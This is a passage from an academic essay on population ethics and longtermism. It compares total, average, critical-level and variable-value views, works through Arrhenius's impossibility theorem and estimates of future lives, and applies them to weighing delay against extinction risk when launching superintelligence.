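On the total view, Z is better than A, although people in Z have lives barely worth living and people in A have very good ones. The view also implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population, however large and happy, a large enough population of people with barely good lives would be better. If the first population's total welfare is T and each barely good life has welfare 1, more than T such lives have a higher total. Parfit imagined the people in Z living on potatoes and Muzak, with nothing terrible in their lives and very little that is good.

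The mere addition argument, which also goes back to Parfit, reaches this conclusion without assuming the total view. It starts with A, our ten people at 10, and adds 990 people at 0.9 without affecting the ten. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have lives worth living and hurt nobody. Suppose everyone then moves to level 1. The original ten lose 9 each, or 90 altogether, while the other 990 gain 0.1 each, or 99 altogether. The result has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality, so it seems better than the unequal population. If the addition didn't make things worse and the levelling made them better, then a thousand people at 1 are better than ten people at 10.

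We can reject this argument at three points. Most of the total view's rivals reject the addition, and Parfit himself came to doubt it in cases where the extra people are much worse off. On a critical-range view, the addition doesn't make things worse, but the two populations are incommensurable, so we can't conclude that the thousand people at 1 are better than A. We could also reject the levelling, but almost nobody wants to do that.

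The philosopher Theodore Sider described a theory that can rank an unequal outcome above an equal one with a higher total. It orders people with positive well-being from best off to worst off and gives each person less weight than the one before. With weights of 1 for the best off and 0.9 for the next, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20 have a total of 120 and a weighted value of 118. If both were at 62, their total would rise to 124, but their weighted value would fall to 117.8. Sider presented the theory only to prove that one can accept mere addition and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and he rejected it because of what it implies about distribution.

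One can also keep the total view but change how it measures the value of each life. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a version that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower goods. We add up each score separately and compare the lower goods only if the higher goods are tied. Under this rule, no number of lives with only potatoes and Muzak can outweigh one life with some higher goods. But the rule also implies that one extra moment of the higher goods for one person matters more than any amount of ordinary pleasure for everybody else. Revised versions give higher goods priority only when the difference in them is large enough, which makes this implication less extreme.

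### What the other views cost

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that D is better than C. On this view, adding one person with a life not worth living to A is better than adding thirty people with lives worth living, because the thirty lower the average more. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

The average view goes wrong in another way when most lives are bad. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants make most people suffer terribly and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children. Most population ethicists consider this absurd, but the public may not agree. Mogensen and several colleagues found that when people compared concrete populations, they tended to think it good to add miserable lives if this raised the average. When asked about such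 additions in the abstract, people tended to disapprove mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad.

Variable-value views soften these results without removing them. Arrhenius (2000) gives an example in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, with k = 0.9 and one person at welfare level 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the view implies that it is better to add the miserable person.

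A k closer to 1 delays such results until the population is larger, but it also makes the view more like the total view. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, asked what follows if the view must agree with mere addition in even a few very weak cases. Given plausible assumptions about how many people live across all of history and how happy they are, two leading versions are then nearly totalist. This is because an extra person with below-average well-being can improve such a large population only if g is still growing almost in proportion to the population's size. These versions therefore imply conclusions that should trouble anyone who adopted them to escape the Repugnant Conclusion.

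Critical-level views count a life between 0 and c as making things worse, even though it is good for the person who lives it. With c = 3, ten people in torment at −97 have a total value of −1,000, but 501 people at 1 have −1,002, so the mildly good lives are worse than the torment. It can even be worse to have more people who are all better off. Ten people at 1 have a total value of −20, while thirty people at 2 have −30. Lowering c makes these cases less extreme but brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, since a large enough population only just above c is better than any smaller one, as E is better than A.

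Defenders of a positive critical level support it because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and because it favours long lives over short ones. With a critical level of c = 3, one long life with welfare of 10 is worth 7, while two shorter lives with welfare of 5 each are worth 4 together.

On a critical-range view with a range from 0 to 3, C and D are incommensurable, so we don't have to say that the miserable person is a better addition than thirty people with good lives, but we can't say that the thirty are better either. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley objects that adding lives with nothing good or bad in them can stop goodness and badness elsewhere from making an outcome better or worse. For example, B is better than A. If we add forty people at level 0 to B, the result still has a higher total than A, but with c = 3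 its value is only 20, compared with 70 for A, so B's ten extra excellent lives no longer make the outcome better.

The Sadistic Conclusion may be less damaging than its name suggests. If we accept that adding mildly good lives can make a population worse, it isn't surprising that adding many of them can be worse than adding one slightly bad life. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable is probably objecting to the first claim.

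### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

All of these costs could mean only that nobody has yet found the right theory. Parfit hoped so. Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking based only on people's well-being can meet the following six conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
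- There is some number of very happy people such that adding them together with one person whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as adding equally many people with barely good lives.
- Some very happy population is at least as good as any population of barely good lives, however large. (This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.)
- It is never better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good lives. (This avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.)
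- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average well-being.

To see why they conflict, suppose that 100 is a very happy life, that 1 to 4 are barely good lives, and that −1 is slightly bad. Suppose also that ten people at 100 are at least as good as any number of barely good lives, and that ten very happy people are enough to make up for one slightly bad life. We can then go round in a circle:

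1. Ten people at 100 with 2,010 at 3 are better than 2,020 people at 2, because everyone is better off.
2. The 2,020 people at 2 are at least as good as twenty people at 100 with 2,000 at 1, because they are equal and have a slightly higher average.
3. Those 2,020 unequal people are at least as good as the same twenty people at 100 with one person at −1. Otherwise it would be better to add the bad life than the 2,000 good ones.
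4. The twenty with the one bad life are at least as good as ten people at 100 with eleven at 4, because the ten extra very happy people make up for the bad life.
5. The ten with the eleven at 4 are at least as good as ten people at 100 with 2,010 at 3, which is the population we started with.

If adding eleven people at 4 makes things worse, adding 2,010 at 3 must be at least as bad. If adding the eleven doesn't make things worse, the result is at least as good as the ten very happy people alone. Those ten alone are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. The 2,020 are in turn better than the ten with 2,010 at 3, because they are equally well off and have a higher average. Either way, the starting population would be better than itself, which is impossible.

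Arrhenius acknowledges that the proof fails if some populations are incommensurable, as they are on critical-range views. He doubts that this helps, because someone who cares only about well-being, and thinks we can compare it between people, has no obvious reason to say that very happy populations and barely happy ones are incommensurable. People who also value something else, such as liberty, have a better reason. Asking what we ought to choose, instead of which outcome is better, does not avoid the problem either, since Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about obligation.

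Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs a ranking that seems at first to contradict the theorem. It avoids both conclusions, treats everyone alike, favours making anyone better off, never disfavours transfers from the better off to the worse off, and has no sudden jumps when well-being changes slightly. The value it gives a population has two parts. One grows with total well-being up to a ceiling, which no number of barely good lives can exceed. The other is a kind of average that multiplies people's well-being together, and it falls to zero if anyone's well-being is zero or below.

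The construction avoids the impossibility by violating Arrhenius's third condition. Suppose a large population is so happy that the part of its value with the ceiling can hardly grow. Adding one slightly bad life would then destroy the other part, and no fixed number of extra happy people could always compensate for it. A second neutral life, or a thousand more, would make no difference. Sakamoto shows that we can't easily repair this, because the impossibility returns if we require that a large enough improvement in everyone else's life can always make up for adding one neutral life.

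### Whether a theory has to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and closely related conclusions means rejecting a premise of every known theorem of this kind, and the total view meets all the other conditions. Some philosophers therefore argue that our intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is mistaken. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer attribute the intuition to biases. For instance, we may be unable to imagine how much a trillion small goods add up to.

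In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors published a joint statement in *Utilitas* agreeing that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. They took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. According to a summary of the statement, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary*, the signatories have different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true, some think it would not matter much if it were, and others think it makes no sense. They all hoped that work in population ethics would focus less on a single consideration.

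Some readers of the summary thought the statement was little more than a call for this change of attention. One of the co-authors replied that it makes a substantive claim, because many researchers had treated avoiding the conclusion as a minimum requirement. It does, but the claim is quite weak. Someone can accept it and still reject the total view mainly because of the Repugnant Conclusion, as long as they treat the conclusion as a serious objection and not an automatic disqualification. The number of signatories also adds less support than it seems to, since those who think the conclusion is true and those who think it is meaningless can't both be right.

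Arrhenius raises a more serious objection. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more convincing one, and proves that the conflict remains. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may therefore have to accept something worse. On the total view, for example, ten people in agony at −100 together with 1,101 people at 1 are better than the ten people in A, because their total is 101. Many people who could tolerate a world of potatoes and Muzak would not accept this.

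### How bad extinction would be

The axiologies disagree about extinction as much as they do about the potatoes and Muzak case. To keep the numbers small, suppose that 100 people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 5. The table shows how much better or worse the outcome is if humanity survives than if it dies out now.

| View | 1,000 future people at 8 | 100,000 future people at 8 | 100,000 future people at 2 |
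|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +8,000 | +800,000 | +200,000 |
| Average | +2.73 | +3.00 | −3.00 |
| Critical level (c = 3) | +5,000 | +500,000 | −100,000 |
| Critical range (0 to 3) | Better | Better, and by more | Incommensurable |
| Variable value (k = 0.9) | +27 | +30 | −30 |

On the total view, extinction is a hundred times worse if it prevents a hundred times as many equally happy lives. Bostrom relies on this proportionality to argue from the size of the future to the overwhelming importance of avoiding extinction. This doesn't imply that we should spend everything on reducing extinction risk, because other projects might also have lasting benefits. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that extinction risk mitigation is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

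Critical-level views support Bostrom just as well if future lives are above the critical level. If they are below it, a larger future is worse, even if everyone in it is glad to be alive. Mogensen applies this to a future predicted by the economist Robin Hanson, where software copies of human minds do most of the work and many exist for only minutes or hours. Such short lives could hardly contain enough well-being to reach a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This future might rank very highly on the total view, but it would be a catastrophe on a critical-level view. On a critical-range view, if all these lives were in the range, the future would be neither better nor worse than extinction.

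On the average view, extinction is bad only if future people would be happier than the average person so far. A future a hundred times larger is only about 10% more valuable, so the average view doesn't support the idea that the stakes grow with the number of possible lives. It can still favour safety over speed. If a delay reduced the future from 100,000 people at 8 to 99,000, the average would fall by about 0.00003, while extinction would lower it by 3. Extinction is therefore about 100,000 times worse than this delay on the average view, compared with only a hundred times worse on the total view.

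This changes if there are many other beings whose lives we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if this background population is large enough, the average view agrees in practice with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average. If our example has ten million others at level 1 instead of the 100 people, adding 1,000 future people at 8 raises the average by 0.0007, and adding 100,000 raises it by 0.069, 99 times as much. Variable-value views converge in a similar way. Someone who holds the average view may therefore have to act much like someone who adds up lives, if the background is large compared with the future.

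On Earth the background would consist mostly of wild animals that have already lived. Mogensen points out that their lives may have been bad on average. The critical level would then be negative, and human survival could raise the average even if human lives were slightly worse than nothing. This seems a poor reason to want humanity to survive. Averaging also makes our judgement about extinction depend on whether distant planets contain life and how happy that life is.

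Variable-value views are closer to the total view if we choose k in line with Spears and Stefánsson's results. With k = 0.999999 in the table's example, the gain from survival is about 8,000 for the short happy future and 761,000 for the long one. There is still a ceiling, so if the future were millions of times larger than the past, adding even more people would eventually make little difference.

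Views on which the distribution of well-being matters have more varied implications. On prioritarian views, benefits matter more the worse off people are, so a bad life counts for more than an equally good one. A larger happy future is still better, but the suffering in it weighs more heavily. For egalitarians, the difficulty is that new people bring new inequalities. Mogensen compares two people, with well-being of 10 and 20, with a thousand people, of whom one is at 10 and the rest are at 20. If we add up the gaps between every pair, the larger population is worse with respect to equality, because it has 999 gaps instead of one. But it also has 498,501 pairs of people who are exactly equal, and if we count those as good, the larger population can be better with respect to equality.

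We can also test Bostrom's claim that his argument works even if only part of what we value adds up across lives. Suppose we give 99% of the weight to the average and 1% to the total. In the table's example, survival is then worth about 83 if the future is short and happy and about 8,000 if it is long and happy. The total soon outweighs the average, so Bostrom's claim is correct as long as the part that adds up has no ceiling and we can trade it off against the rest.

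The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that the value of excellence in art or science is more like an average than a total, because a great career can be worse overall if it continues too long at a lower standard. Someone who cared only about such excellence would have no reason to want as many future people as possible.

A partly aggregative theory also brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. If 1% of the weight goes to the total, a large enough population of barely good lives is better than any very happy population. It takes 992 people at level 1 to outweigh the ten people in A, compared with 101 on the total view. If the happy population is very large, the two views require almost the same number. Replacing the total with a critical-level sum prevents this, but then a vast future is worth having only if the lives in it are above the critical level. So anyone who wants to support Bostrom's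 conclusion because the future could be so large, and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, needs some confidence that future lives would be considerably better than barely worth living.

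## Estimating how many future lives are at stake

On the total view, how bad extinction would be depends mostly on how many people would otherwise have lived. Estimates run from about 20 billion to 10⁵⁸, partly because they measure different things. The highest are for how many lives the reachable universe could support, while the lowest are projections of how many people will be born if present trends in fertility continue. To decide when to launch superintelligence, we need the expected number of future people, which we get by multiplying the number of people in each possible future by that future's probability and adding up the results.

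### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many lives we lose for every second's delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He first assumed that computers would run most future minds and that these minds would have experiences like ours:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Computers powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so all the stars together could power 10⁵⁵.
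3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so the computers could run 10³⁸ minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives.
5. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that computers could run minds, Bostrom also gave an estimate that assumes an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological people. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, which he describes as over ten trillion.

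The simulated figure depends most on the second step, for which Bostrom used an unpublished manuscript about computers that nobody knows how to build yet. The biological figure assumes that an average star could support more people than the Earth does now, although most stars are dim red dwarfs. With 300 million people per star, the loss would be about 10¹² lives a second. That is still a huge number, which is all that mattered to Bostrom. But none of these figures accounts for the chance that people never settle the supercluster.

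Bostrom estimated the total number of future lives, rather than the loss per second, in his 2013 paper on existential risk and again in *Superintelligence* (2014). The table converts all the totals into 100-year lives.

| Bostrom's estimate | Future lives | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | A billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years |
| 2013, biological people in space | 10³² | People settle the accessible universe |
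| 2013, simulated people | 10⁵² | Computers run most future minds |
| 2014, biological people in space | 10³⁵ | A tenth of reachable stars have a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years |
| 2014, simulated people | 10⁵⁸ | A mature civilization turns the energy of reachable stars into computation |

Bostrom used the smallest of these numbers, 10¹⁶ lives, for his best-known claim about risk. He argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

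### The general case for longtermism

This reasoning is the basis of longtermism, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes roughly as the view that making the distant future go better is among today's most important moral tasks. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a more ambitious version, that our effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. It argues that we should expect a vast number of future people and can predictably affect how things go for them. The argument also requires the moral premise, stated in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley), that the importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens.

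Greaves and MacAskill start with how long humanity might last. Our species has survived natural dangers for over 200,000 years, which suggests at least another 87,000 if we consider those dangers alone. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years. Humans might do better, since we live all over the world and have technology, or worse, since some of that technology could kill us. For the number of people, Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios by Toby Newberry:

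| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital people | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital people | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario we consider possible. A 50% chance that humanity will die out immediately only halves the expected number, but even a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Because they don't want their case to depend on such speculative scenarios, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes both space settlement and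 digital people.

They then ask how many lives $100 saves in expectation. For comparison, they estimate that giving out bednets against malaria saves a life for about $4,000, counting only lives saved in the near future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
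| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety is better than bednets, and it has the least evidence to support it. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Experts mostly gave probabilities higher than 0.1%, but nobody had measured what the spending would achieve. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) points out that the standard case for longtermism concentrates on a small set of risks and choices, and this set shrinks further if we assume a smaller future.

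Greaves and MacAskill also offer an argument to people who are neutral about whether future people exist. A superintelligence with bad goals, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a huge population for as long as civilization lasts. Preventing this would improve the lives of people who were going to exist in some form anyway, so even someone who sees nothing bad in extinction can have a reason to care how many people will live in the future.

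### Risk that recurs every year

Bostrom multiplied a small reduction in risk by all the lives that the Earth could support. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that those lives depend on humanity also surviving every later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, we would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

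Suppose that the risk of extinction is 0.1% every year, forever. The chance that humanity survives for one year is 0.999, the chance that it survives for two is 0.999², and so on. The expected number of future years is the sum of these chances:

0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … = 0.999 / 0.001 = 999

The expected future is therefore about 1,000 years long, even if the Earth stays habitable for a billion. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, 100 million are born each year, which gives about 10¹¹ future lives over that time. Reducing this year's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save about 1,000 lives in expectation, compared with the 100 million that Bostrom calculated.

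Removing this year's risk completely would raise the expected future by only one year, from 999 to 1,000. The gain would be much larger only if later risk were lower. The next table assumes the risk stays at 0.1% for a century and then falls.

| Yearly risk after the first century | Expected future | Gain from removing this year's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 9,100 years | 9 years |
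| 1 in a million | 900,000 years | 900 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 90 million years | 90,000 years |

So anyone who thinks that risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value must believe that the risk will fall to a very low level. Philosophers call this belief the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase coined by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dangerous period must also be short. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers an action that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the action is worth 160 centuries of human life at today's level. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the action is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

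Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom could reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will spend more on safety and less on extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that each country would prefer to let the others pay for safety.

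He leaves aside the possibility that superintelligence itself could end the dangerous period, which is the most important possibility for a launch decision. Bostrom has long argued that superintelligence could help remove other existential risks. If he is right, we would lose a very long future in a failed launch. But the loss would be far smaller than Bostrom's totals imply if humanity would still face new dangers every century after a successful launch.

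We can also reply to Thorstad without being confident that risk will fall. Suppose we are 99% sure that it will stay at 0.1% a year, and give the last row of the table a 1% chance of being right. The expected length of the future is then about 900,000 years, nearly all of which comes from the 1% chance. This is a good reply if we are willing to let our conclusion depend on an unlikely possibility.

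Thorstad's correction also greatly changes practical estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk from all sources is 20% per century and the spending helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

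### Discounting future lives

A constant risk of extinction has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, because both reduce the weight of each later year by a fixed proportion. But we discount for extinction risk because a future person may never live, whereas a pure time preference gives their life less weight simply because it comes later, even if they are certain to live.

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for 1/1.01⁵⁰⁰ of a life today, or about 0.7%. At 0.1% a year, the same life counts for about 61%. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change to allow for the chance of extinction, and added almost nothing for pure time preference.

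A pure time preference of 1% a year makes the size of the future nearly irrelevant. If the population stays constant, all later generations together count for no more than the next hundred years would without discounting. Even 10⁵² lives count for only about as much as one life today if they are 12,000 years away. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some time discounting. It could hold if the rate fell towards zero, but hardly at a fixed 1%, since settling the supercluster would take millions of years.

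Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case would fail with even a modest rate of pure time preference. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, for reasons like the one Parfit illustrates with his example of the broken glass. Economists are more divided. In a survey of experts on discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero. Some philosophers think we may give extra weight to our own contemporaries, much as we do to friends. This is a more plausible reason to give future people less weight than the date at which they live, but anyone who accepts it has given up the impersonal perspective.

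Discounting for extinction risk is compatible with the impersonal perspective, because it only corrects for the chance that people won't exist. But we can't use a fixed rate to judge a decision that would change the risk. If a careful launch would lower the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would also lower the discount rate we should apply to everything after it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show how extinction risk differs from the ordinary risk of dying. A selfish person discounts the future for both, because either would end their life, but a family whose births replace its deaths only has to discount for extinction, which would kill the children too. They conclude that people who acknowledge a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. Like Thorstad's similar result, this applies only to risk that will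 continue whatever we do. If one investment could end most of the risk, a higher risk would be a reason to make it.

### Falling birth rates

Most of these estimates assume that people will fill the space available to them, but Thorstad points out that people are having fewer children. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now, and in most developed countries the number has been below two for decades. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline.

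If fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, each generation would be about four-fifths as large as the one before. If four billion people are born over the next thirty years, the total number of future births would then be roughly 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 billion. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project between 20 and 30 billion births at this fertility rate, and only about 30 billion even at 1.8 children per woman.

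These numbers would reverse Parfit's conclusion about nuclear war. If today's eight billion people will have at most 30 billion descendants, the 80 million survivors of the 99% war would have at most about 300 million, provided fertility stayed just as low. The difference between peace and the 99% war would then be far greater than the difference between the 99% war and extinction. Thorstad similarly concludes that preventing ordinary wars and famines, or raising birth rates, might be about as important as preventing extinction.

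One could reply that groups with many children will eventually make up most of the population, or that technology will make it easier to raise children. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in the most fertile groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop the decline. These answers are reasonable for the next century or two, but the projection extends much further than anyone has been able to predict birth rates. Even a 1% chance of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario adds 10¹² lives to the expected number, more than thirty times the whole projection. Digital people would not depend on human fertility at all, and Thorstad notes that their designers could program them to want to multiply. The projection is therefore a poor guide to the expected number of future people after superintelligence, though it is a good guide to the most likely number if life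 goes on much as it does now.

### How long our influence lasts

Even if the future is vast, we may not be able to affect much of it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and that hardly anyone has predicted the effects of their actions centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that extinction is an exception because it would be permanent, so the benefit of preventing it would last as long as humanity does.

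Tarsney tests this reply by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on extinction risks would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by a small amount, p. After that, the benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, which makes it irrelevant whether the research succeeded. For example, a later war might kill everyone anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to replace it. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the value of the research is:

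p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here v(t) is the value of civilization in year t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has nullified the benefit by then. If people settle space in every direction at a constant speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. This growth can outpace the exponential decline for a while, but the decline always becomes faster eventually.

To estimate p, Tarsney assumed that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chances by one percentage point. That would take 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He meant this estimate to be very pessimistic. If settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million people, the research is the better choice as long as r is below about 0.0135% a year. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each new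 planet before moving on, so he slows the expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light. The research is then the better choice only if r is below 0.00145% a year.

If people never leave the Earth, the research is the better choice only if six billion years of healthy life each year, multiplied by p and divided by r, comes to at least 10,000. This requires r to be below about 1 in 80 million a year, but that limit depends heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply that $1 million reduces risk by 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's estimate. If we use their figure and ignore the different starting dates, the research is the better choice even if r is 0.6% a year. How much we can reduce the risk may therefore matter as much as how many people will ever live.

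### Cluelessness

Some critics object that we have no idea whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. If you go shopping today, you may delay someone's journey home, change which child they conceive, and so change who lives for thousands of years. Greaves and MacAskill reply that you have no reason to think these effects will be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. The expected effects of AI safety research don't cancel out, because it is more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous.

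A harder case is a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and would never have considered hastening the scientific revolution. We may be just as unaware of what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can allow for possibilities we haven't thought of, but still have to choose using the information we have. This explains why the medieval longtermist might have been rational, but it gives us little confidence that our own plans will help.

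Critics also complain that the probabilities are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill calculate what we would have to believe for bednets to be better than AI safety. For example, we could expect only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion would reduce this risk by a relative 0.001%. They consider this combination unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious. Thorstad replies that we should also doubt the models. Earlier authors overlooked recurring risk and falling birth rates, each of which can change the answer by a factor of thousands, so they have probably overlooked other things.

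The objection applies to launch dates most strongly when we ask which policy would reduce the risk. Between 2003 and 2014, for example, Bostrom changed his mind about whether an early superintelligence would be safer, though his values had hardly changed. Someone who had acted on his earlier argument would have tried to protect the same future people by hurrying instead of waiting.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

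If the future might contain enough people, even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs any ordinary good. In 2013, Bostrom assumed a 1% chance that his estimate of 10⁵² future lives was correct and considered reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is 0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's stated result, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is ten billion times too low on his own figures. Someone who maximises expected value should prefer this reduction in risk to saving a billion people from certain death.

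Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many think it shows that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values. Tarsney found that his results partly depend on fanaticism. Allowing for uncertainty about r and about space settlement made the case for longtermism more robust, but on some plausible views about the world, most of the expected value came from very unlikely and enormous futures.

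Ignoring probabilities below some threshold causes trouble when many people contribute to the same project. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which $1 billion lowers the chance of an asteroid collision by 1 in 120,000, so a gift of $10,000 lowers it by only 1 in 12 billion. If each of 100,000 donors ignores a chance that small, nobody pays for the project, even if they all agree it is worth the money.

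This argument supports acting on a tiny chance of making a difference, but not relying on a tiny chance that the future is vast. Only the problem of relying on a vast future matters much for a launch, because a government that could lower the launch risk from 10% to 5% would have a 5% chance of making a difference. Even on Geruso and Spears's projection of at most 30 billion future births, the reduction would save up to 1.5 billion future lives in expectation, as well as 400 million of the people alive now. Someone who ignores all tiny probabilities would still have a strong reason to make the launch safer, but would need a separate argument, based on reasonably likely futures, to accept a very long delay.

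## Weighing delay against extinction risk when all possible people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would prevent far more lives than any realistic delay in settling space, even if every second of delay prevents over ten trillion. He therefore rejected the apparent conclusion that somebody who counts all possible people has an overwhelming reason to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and he estimated how much delay a gain in safety is worth.

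### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He didn't show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose that a good future could last T years, that we have a probability p of reaching it, and that its value is proportional to its length. Its expected value is then p × T. If a delay of D years raises p by 0.01, the expected value becomes (p + 0.01) × (T − D), so the delay is worthwhile as long as

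D < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01)

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is only one billion years and p is 0.99, the limit is 1% of T, or 10 million years. If p is 0.5, the limit is almost 20 million years, because one percentage point is then a larger share of our chances.

A more populous future makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion, so the number of lives per second doesn't appear in this formula, and the huge loss from delay is no reason to prefer speed to safety. A year's delay loses about a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a billion.

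The calculation assumes that value grows with duration. Bostrom's reason was that stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, and each year of delay wastes roughly the same amount. Somebody with a pure time preference of 1% a year would accept only about one year of delay to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point.

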